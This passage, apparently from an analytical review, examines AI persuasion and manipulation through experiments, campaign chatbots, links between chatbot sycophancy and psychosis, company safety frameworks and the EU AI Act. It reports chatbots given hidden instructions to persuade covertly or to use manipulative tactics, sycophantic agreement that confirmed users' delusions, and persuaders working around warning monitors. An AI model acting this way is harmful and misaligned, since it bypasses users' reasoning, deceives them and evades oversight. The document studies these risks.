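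Wardens do less well on the same comparison. In the simulations, after adjusting for differences between scenarios and models, the warden cut the success rate of manipulators from 32.2 to 7.4 percent (an odds ratio of 0.17) and that of honest assistants from 93.0 to 82.3 percent (0.35). In the logistic model, it added 1.8 units of resistance to manipulation and 1.0 unit to honest help, so more than half of its effect on manipulation was general caution. The balance was probably better in the human experiment. If honest assistants succeeded 90 percent of the time without a warden, their 8.6-point loss would mean an odds ratio of 0.49, compared with 0.23 for manipulators.

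General suspicion can weaken deliberative control, because people can't weigh reasons they have already dismissed. Someone who rejects everything a chatbot writes is safe from manipulation by it, but even its good arguments couldn't correct their mistakes.

The warnings may be less harmful in this respect, since Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. In *Just the facts*, AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when it said it aimed to change people's minds. Knowing a chatbot's purpose may weaken a one-sided case on a disputed policy more than it weakens good evidence against a false theory. Neither experiment tested both kinds of argument, so this is a guess.

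### The protector's influence

A warden also persuades the people it protects. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their own monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and warn that someone with bad incentives could use it to steer people. In their experiment, the dismissable warnings changed people's choices without making them any more aware of manipulation. Across all the groups, 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. People may have resisted because they reconsidered, or because a warning made the recommended option less attractive.

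In the warden simulations, manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden's warning included reasons for suspicion than when it only signalled a risk. This suggests that the explanation accounted for much of the protection, but the listeners were language models, and people may respond differently.

Following a warden's advice without checking it isn't necessarily a loss of control if people have good reasons for choosing that warden, just as relying on a doctor isn't. A warden supplied by the company that runs the chatbot would be a poor choice, since the company could decide which kinds of influence the warden ignores. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend independent audits of the warden, and recommend running it on the user's own device so that no company can collect data on who is easiest to steer.

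### Stronger persuaders

Any of these protections might fail against a more capable persuader. A warden can't warn people about a tactic it doesn't detect. The persuaders in these experiments also had little chance to adapt, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr hid from their chatbot what people had read about it, and the warden sent its notes privately. A persuader that could take warnings into account might learn to work around them.

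So far, there is no clear sign that warnings are losing their effect. Orchinik and Rand tested the same general warning against GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5 and found no significant difference in the share of persuasion it removed. Showing people the instructions given to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 also removed about half of its persuasive effect. But these experiments covered different issues, and newer models aren't always more persuasive, so the results can't show how protection changes as AI becomes more persuasive.

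The missing trial would test one protection against persuaders of increasing strength, on the same issues, randomly assigning people to both the persuader and the protection. If the protection's odds ratio stayed constant as success rates rose, people's defences would still be working, even close to saturation. It would be more worrying for deliberative control if the odds ratio moved towards 1 long before saturation, while many people were still refusing, because the protection would be losing its effect against stronger persuaders.

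## Persuasion in everyday use: attention, refusal and vulnerable users

Outside the laboratory, most people are protected because they never have the persuasive conversation. The experiments described so far couldn't measure this protection, because researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Under the refusal test, people keep some control as long as they could have declined to listen. It therefore matters how often people decline in everyday life, and which people don't.

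### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

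- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when it fitted the topic. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

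Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation. On a yes/no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot persuaded about 1 percentage point more people, which isn't distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation persuaded 21 points more.

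Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss UBI. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of users still never encountered UBI. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Most other political issues would have come up less often. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent.

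But limited reach explains only part of the difference. Being assigned the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect of assignment by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So limited reach roughly halved the chatbot's effect, and its smaller effect on the people it did reach accounts for a further factor of about five. These factors are rough because the interval for the effect on the people it reached runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SD.

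The covert arguments were probably weak because they were short. The sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain the weakness. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that they had secretly told to argue that social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced version, it moved views by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost vanished after nine.

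The covert chatbot partly passes the refusal test. Its users could talk about something else, and usually did, but they couldn't decline an argument for or against UBI if they didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Some seem to have noticed, since its users rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers, which is plausible, although during the eight weeks users trusted the covert chatbot as much as the ordinary one and sent it about as many messages.

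A company could try much harder than this by training a model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, steering many topics at once, choosing which sources the chatbot cites, or continuing for years. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, though eight weeks is a short time to look for a buildup.

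Even a shift of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election. If a chatbot moved 1 percent of its users from opposing a proposal to supporting it, the gap between the two sides would change by 2 points among all its users. If a quarter of voters used that chatbot, the overall gap would change by half a point.

### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns have a harder time getting attention because they contact people who haven't agreed to talk. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to even engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. The reply rates from 2026 mostly support this.

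Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text undecided voters. More than 1.1 million people received messages and a little over 10,000 (about one in 110) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but without a control group nobody can tell whether the assistant helped.

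If all of those 10,000 people had held conversations as persuasive as the open one about UBI, the assistant would have gained about 2,100 votes, equal to 0.2 percent of the people it texted. The real number was probably much smaller, since some people who reply to a campaign text only want the texts to stop.

Companies that sell these chatbots give higher figures. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political puts the reply rate at 5 to 10 percent and says 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But his company's 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The reply rate and the conversation count could both be right if the company texts each person several times.

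Campaigns in the November midterms used chatbots to listen as well as to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots so that more voters would feel heard. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the same report's finding that 1.7 percent of one campaign's targeted voters replied and 10 to 20 percent of those talked for an hour or more, which is about 2 or 3 in every thousand people targeted. These voters talked for at least four times as long as people in the expert comparison, but they were probably lonely, unusually interested in politics, or fond of arguing with a machine.

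The difficulty of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of that $48 to $75 presumably goes to getting people to read them.

### What weak effects in the world mean

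Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. One argument is that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated campaign ads, which came to at least $187 million, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because an AI-generated ad can't answer a viewer's objections, polls are wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. The low reply rates support the conclusion much better.

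Simon agrees that real-world effects will be limited, but he thinks AI can persuade people. In his view, persuading them is easy compared with getting their attention.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch, who rates AI below an average professional, counts capturing attention as part of persuasion, so a chatbot whose texts nobody answers is a poor persuader. If persuasion starts only once someone is listening, the same chatbot may be an excellent one. The broader definition is better for judging whether AI could win over anyone it targeted, because people who ignore a text have resisted it, while the narrower one is better for judging the danger to people already talking to a chatbot.

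More people may start such conversations themselves. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, 15 percent of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Claude did not need to win her attention, and a biased answer could have decided her vote.

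Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in one week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These figures count conversations, so the share of people who ask for such recommendations could be higher. If someone has 200 conversations before an election and asks about her ballot in one of them, that request makes up only half a percent of her conversations, even if she follows the advice.

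### People who don't turn away

A chatbot can persuade people only if it has their attention, and this limit gives the least protection to those who talk to chatbots most. Some of them bring a chatbot their fears, their relationships and nearly every decision they make. Three kinds of data give some idea of how many of these heavy users are harmed.

AI companies can estimate how many of their users show warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as neglecting real relationships or obligations for it. The two groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, these shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

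OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users are psychotic or manic. A detector that finds them all but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag about 17 people, about 10 of them wrongly. The estimate also counts people who are unwell, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. Some overlap between chatbot use and mental illness is inevitable, since surveys in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that 24 to 48.7 percent of users turn to chatbots for help with their mental health.

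Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure the influence itself by using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for "reality distortion" if Claude confirms a user's delusion or gives the user fabricated information.

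Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or confronted people they suspected. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it, typically with reactions such as "It wasn't me." The true rates may be higher, because few people return to a chatbot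 to report that they regret following its advice.

Clinical records provide the third kind of data. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. According to those notes, chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 patients. The search misses anyone who never saw a clinician, or whose clinician didn't ask about chatbots.

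| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for reality distortion | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of an adopted distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |
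| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of action against the user's values | Conversations | 0.018% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use made worse | Mental health patients | 0.013% |

Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate converges with OpenAI's, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a week or of individual messages.

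The same rate per conversation can also mean very different numbers of people affected. If every conversation carried a 0.048 percent risk of a distorted belief, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have a 13 percent chance of forming at least one in that time. The cases almost certainly cluster among a few vulnerable people, so the real share of such users affected is much lower. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their data can't show how much lower.

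### Persuasion, agreement or illness

In most of these cases, the chatbot seems to have agreed with people more than it persuaded them. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs was by flattering users and confirming what they believed, and that it rarely made things up. Users usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who came to harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and in 21.2 percent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. The study had no comparison group, and ordinary conversations may also contain a lot of flattery.

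Agreement can be manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if it strengthens a belief by misrepresenting information. The standard persuasion experiment would miss this influence because it measures how far people move towards a position that the researchers chose, rather than one the user chose. A chatbot with no skill at changing minds could do serious harm just by never disagreeing.

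Illness is clearly also part of the explanation. Of the 28 patients Bergson and colleagues found, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires.

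It is hard to tell from individual cases how much a chatbot contributed to a person's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors looked for a physical cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode.

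*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence can't establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. People who are becoming ill may simply talk to chatbots more. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and factual errors. This seems the most likely explanation, since friends and relatives would usually challenge an odd belief or tire of hearing about it, while a chatbot can keep agreeing for hours.

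If that is right, developers could reduce the harm by making chatbots disagree more, without making them less persuasive in general. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations. This estimate measures how ChatGPT behaves, and doesn't yet show that fewer people became ill.

Handing over decisions is a different problem because the user may have no false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues describe people who spent 50 to 100 exchanges at a time asking Claude what to write to a romantic interest and sent its words almost unchanged. Relying on advice isn't necessarily a loss of control, but someone who later regrets the message fails the review test. Someone who can't decide whether to shower or eat without asking Claude may fail the refusal test, because they no longer seem able to do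 without its answer.

### A threshold for some people

The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion, which Moore and colleagues quote, is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. A deluded person therefore fails the reasons test on that belief almost by definition. If he also keeps returning to the chatbot when he wants to stop, he fails the refusal test too.

He may well pass the review test. Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude still held them at the end, and these conversations received more favourable ratings than average. Like the cult recruit, these people approve of what happened to them, but their approval is poor evidence that they were in control. A few of them have probably crossed the control threshold, in the sense that a chatbot strengthened a belief they could no longer weigh. It is still unknown how much of the lost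 control was due to the chatbot and how much to the illness.

A large effect on a few people would barely change the average. If a chatbot moved 7 in 10,000 people from 0 to 100 on a belief scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.07 points. An experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 3 points, and there would be a 70 percent chance that its chatbot group included nobody the chatbot could affect. People in the middle of a crisis are also unlikely to sign up for a study.

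A persuader also wouldn't have to be superhuman to cross such a threshold, because in the logistic model, lowering someone's resistance has the same effect as improving the persuader. A man who hasn't slept for four days and has stopped seeing his friends may have so little resistance that an ordinary chatbot could cross it.

There may not be a sharp threshold, either. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that signs of actual disempowerment became more common as users' vulnerability, attachment and dependence increased. But they rated each of these factors on only four levels, from none to severe, which is too coarse to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

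## The lines drawn by AI companies and by law

AI companies and lawmakers have to decide what to do about persuasive systems whether or not a sharp threshold exists. Google DeepMind has described a level of manipulative ability that calls for extra safeguards, and OpenAI rated its models on a four-level persuasion scale until 2025. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI, and its ban is the only one of these three lines that is mainly about whether people keep control of their decisions.

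### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind manages risks through "critical capability levels", abilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new level for harmful manipulation, adding to existing levels for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

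Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at this level if it is good enough at manipulation to "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do when they interact with it in situations that the company has identified as high-stakes. This must also reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

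The framework doesn't define "systematically" or "substantially". "Systematically" presumably means that the model can produce the change reliably in many people, so one user who drifts into a delusion wouldn't be enough. "Substantially" means the change must be large, but the framework gives no number. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16.1 points. Many people would call that substantial, yet the company's own tests put the model well below the level.

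A model can also do a lot of harm while barely changing the average user's behavior. A chatbot that persuaded one in every thousand of its 100 million users to stop taking a medicine they needed would endanger 100,000 people. Whether that change is "substantial" depends on whether the word refers to the change in the average user or in the people who stopped.

The framework recommends only moderate security against theft for a model at this level, partly because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning would be much weaker if people's resistance no longer affected the outcome. The level therefore makes most sense if it is well short of saturation.

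Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches the level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and prepares a response. If the company judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

The company can still release a model that reaches the level if an internal body first accepts a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The company may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

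### Testing Gemini against the level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model that was told to argue for a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it was allowed but not required to use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Everyone rated their view before and after, and the researchers also recorded whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

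The company compares the two groups with an odds ratio. For example, if 20 percent of the flashcard group and 30 percent of the chatbot group signed a petition, the odds ratio would be about 1.7.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both had more influence than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant, and neither came near an alert threshold.

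The study could easily have missed a real difference between the models. Even if all 421 people had talked to the same model, the odds ratio of 1.7 in the example would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.6. A new model would have to be much more persuasive than its predecessor for the study to detect the difference.

Flashcards are also a weak baseline, since conversations with AI usually persuade people more than written messages do. Beating them doesn't show that a model has crossed the expert threshold. The odds ratio also doesn't show how the model persuaded people. Gemini was allowed to manipulate people but could also give them good reasons, and both count equally towards its score.

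Google DeepMind uses a separate propensity test to count how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the researchers told it to persuade and when they only asked it to help a user decide. The company found no sign that this made Gemini 3 Pro more effective, and it relies mainly on effectiveness to decide whether a model has reached the level.

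This choice follows from El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between harm from the process and harm in the outcome. The company accepts that manipulation can damage people's autonomy, but its framework focuses on outcomes such as financial loss or damage to democracy. A model that often bypassed people's reasoning without causing severe harm would stay below the level.

Newer models have remained below it too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a summary of safety results published in August, reports that the model had some influence on beliefs and behaviour in one-on-one conversations but didn't reach the alert threshold. It adds that tests may not reveal a model's full ability, and that people could misuse the model on a larger scale.

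### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. Each risk had a scale from low to critical.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as very poor written content | Below the expert threshold |
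| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article | Below the expert threshold |
| High | As persuasive as people who change opinion across a whole country | Expert threshold |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests | Saturation threshold |

OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained critical.

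The critical level comes closest to what Altman and Musk seem to have had in mind. Reaching it still wouldn't establish a loss of control, because people sometimes have good reasons to act against their own interests, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. The scale has a wide gap between medium and high. An AI that beats professional canvassers in a short conversation does much more than match an average news article, but much less than change a country's opinion.

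One of OpenAI's tests used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models replied to existing posts, and human evaluators rated how persuasive the models' and forum users' replies were. A model's percentile was the chance that one of its replies would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. In early 2025, OpenAI placed its leading models between the 80th and 90th percentiles and reserved the term "superhuman" for anything above the 95th.

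In Elo terms, the 80th percentile is a lead of about 240 points over a typical forum user, and the 95th is a lead of about 510. A model that passes the 95th percentile hasn't necessarily crossed the expert threshold, because the comparison is with typical forum users rather than the best persuaders. Evaluators also judged how persuasive an argument seemed, not whether it changed their own minds.

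Another test, MakeMePay, had one language model play a con artist and another play someone who had just received $100. OpenAI recorded how often the con artist got a payment and how much money it got. GPT-4.5 succeeded more often than earlier models partly by asking for only $2 or $3, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more money. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a language model may hand over imaginary money for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person to give up real money.

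### Dropping persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version (OpenAI, 2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Persuasion also isn't among the less developed risks that the company is still researching.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify under the updated framework. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would address persuasion through rules against using its products for political manipulation and by investigating influence campaigns.

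Most of AI's effect on political views disappears within months, which gives this decision some support, since it means a changed opinion is usually neither severe nor irreversible. But votes and bank transfers are hard to take back.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, said OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk and might now treat it as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change, which ended a requirement to test fine-tuned models. This change also matters for persuasion because further training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

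Rules about use can stop a campaign that asks ChatGPT to manipulate voters, but they don't measure how persuasive ChatGPT is. They also don't address the accidental persuasion that Altman worried about six months later, because nobody is breaking a rule in that case.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has also not set a line for persuasion. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the other companies' frameworks, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous. It made no commitments about them because the company thought persuasion wasn't yet understood well enough.

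xAI does test for harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", but its test involves no humans. In MakeMeSay, a game OpenAI developed, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first. It loses if the other model guesses the word.

Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a small model, down from 13 percent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that because Grok 4.20 did badly at such a simple game, its persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

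That conclusion is hard to accept because Grok 4 also did badly at the game, yet it raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points when Costello and colleagues let it invent evidence. Tricking a model into saying "lighthouse" takes a different skill from making a false claim sound well supported. Although a high score might be a reason to worry, we can't infer much from a low one about how a model affects people.

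### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), it is illegal to sell or use an AI system when four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
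3. This causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition makes this a test of control rather than of persuasive strength. It also covers both explanations for why long lists of claims persuade people. Someone who carefully weighs 30 false claims may be deliberating well but is not making an informed decision, and neither is someone who stops thinking after the tenth claim and gives in. A regulator could therefore apply the ban without determining which response is more common.

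The law also comes close to two of the three tests of control. Its introductory text covers techniques that people notice but are "not able to control or resist", which resembles the refusal test. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether people might have decided differently if they had been fully aware of the influence. This resembles the review test, but the guidelines aren't binding, and courts ultimately decide how to interpret the law.

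The standard persuasion experiment measures the third condition, but only for groups. An experiment could show that a sales chatbot led more people to move their savings into a risky fund, but not which of them would have left their money alone without the chatbot. The law also protects groups, so the experiment could still support a case about a group.

An honest adviser also changes people's decisions, so the third condition means little without the first two. The word "purposefully" in the first condition may cause trouble, because its meaning is unclear for a chatbot that learned to flatter people without anyone intending it. The second condition reduces this problem by covering effects as well as aims.

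The harm condition excludes many cases in which people clearly lose control. A cinema that used AI to flash the name of a drink on the screen would bypass its customers' reasoning, but buying an unwanted drink isn't significant harm. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it may better fit some harm to isolated or ill users.

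None of the conditions sets a numerical threshold. The law uses the words "appreciably", "materially" and "significant", so regulators and courts must decide how much impairment or harm is too much. This makes violations hard to detect automatically, but a single figure for persuasive effect would not distinguish a proof by Euclid from a skilled swindler's pitch.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Every company that follows the code's safety chapter must consider harmful manipulation, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. One developer's framework, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025),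 uses the same four risks as its main categories.

The Code covers AI that strategically distorts beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially over several turns of conversation and when people can't reasonably detect the influence. Companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, but they choose the measure and the values themselves.

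OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, about three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

### The lines compared

| Line | What it measures | Baseline | What follows | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Changes in beliefs and behaviour | Flashcards | Closer assessment and a response plan | Expert, but with a much weaker opponent |
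| Google DeepMind's critical level | Large changes that add severe harm | A world without generative AI | Safeguards and an approved safety case before release | None |
| OpenAI's high level (2023–2025) | Persuasiveness of content | People who change national opinion | No release | Expert |
| OpenAI's critical level (2023–2025) | Ability to make almost anyone act against their interests | None | No further development | Saturation |
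| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Impaired decisions that lead to significant harm | What people would otherwise have decided | A ban and possible fines | Control |
| Code of Practice | Levels that each company defines | Each company's choice | Measures to make the risk acceptable | Depends on the company |

The same system can cross one of these lines without crossing another. Suppose a company deliberately builds a chatbot that talks one person in a thousand out of their savings with an invented story about a sick child. It would meet all four conditions of the EU's ban. But in a test like Google DeepMind's, with 421 people talking to the chatbot, it would have about a 66 percent chance of swindling nobody. An honest chatbot that persuaded nearly every smoker to quit would have a very large odds ratio in the same test, but it would be legal.

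## Experiments that could detect a loss of deliberative control

A test of persuasive effect can place an AI system above or below a company's threshold without showing whether the people it persuaded still controlled their decisions. Some recent studies come closer to showing this because they also record what the persuader did or how the target's belief changed during the conversation.

### Counting manipulative messages

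*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Google DeepMind study than the company's 610-person test of Gemini. It included nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For others, the same model had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate them and was told not to deceive them. A control group read one-sided flip cards.

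The researchers again measured propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, or how much people change. To measure propensity, they had a language model check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when they instructed Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only the hidden goal.

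The table shows one measure of efficacy, the share of people who switched to the persuader's side after starting on the other.

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the manipulation but did not significantly change how many people switched, signed a petition or donated. Most of Gemini's influence there probably came from something other than the eight tactics.

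In the health conversations, by contrast, people chose between two invented food supplements, and significantly more of them switched when Gemini had instructions to manipulate. Manipulation may matter more when a model's ordinary arguments are weak, and participants rated Gemini as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell how much manipulation the health participants encountered.

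Some tactics may backfire. People changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that blamed an outside group or cast doubt on institutions such as the news media. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

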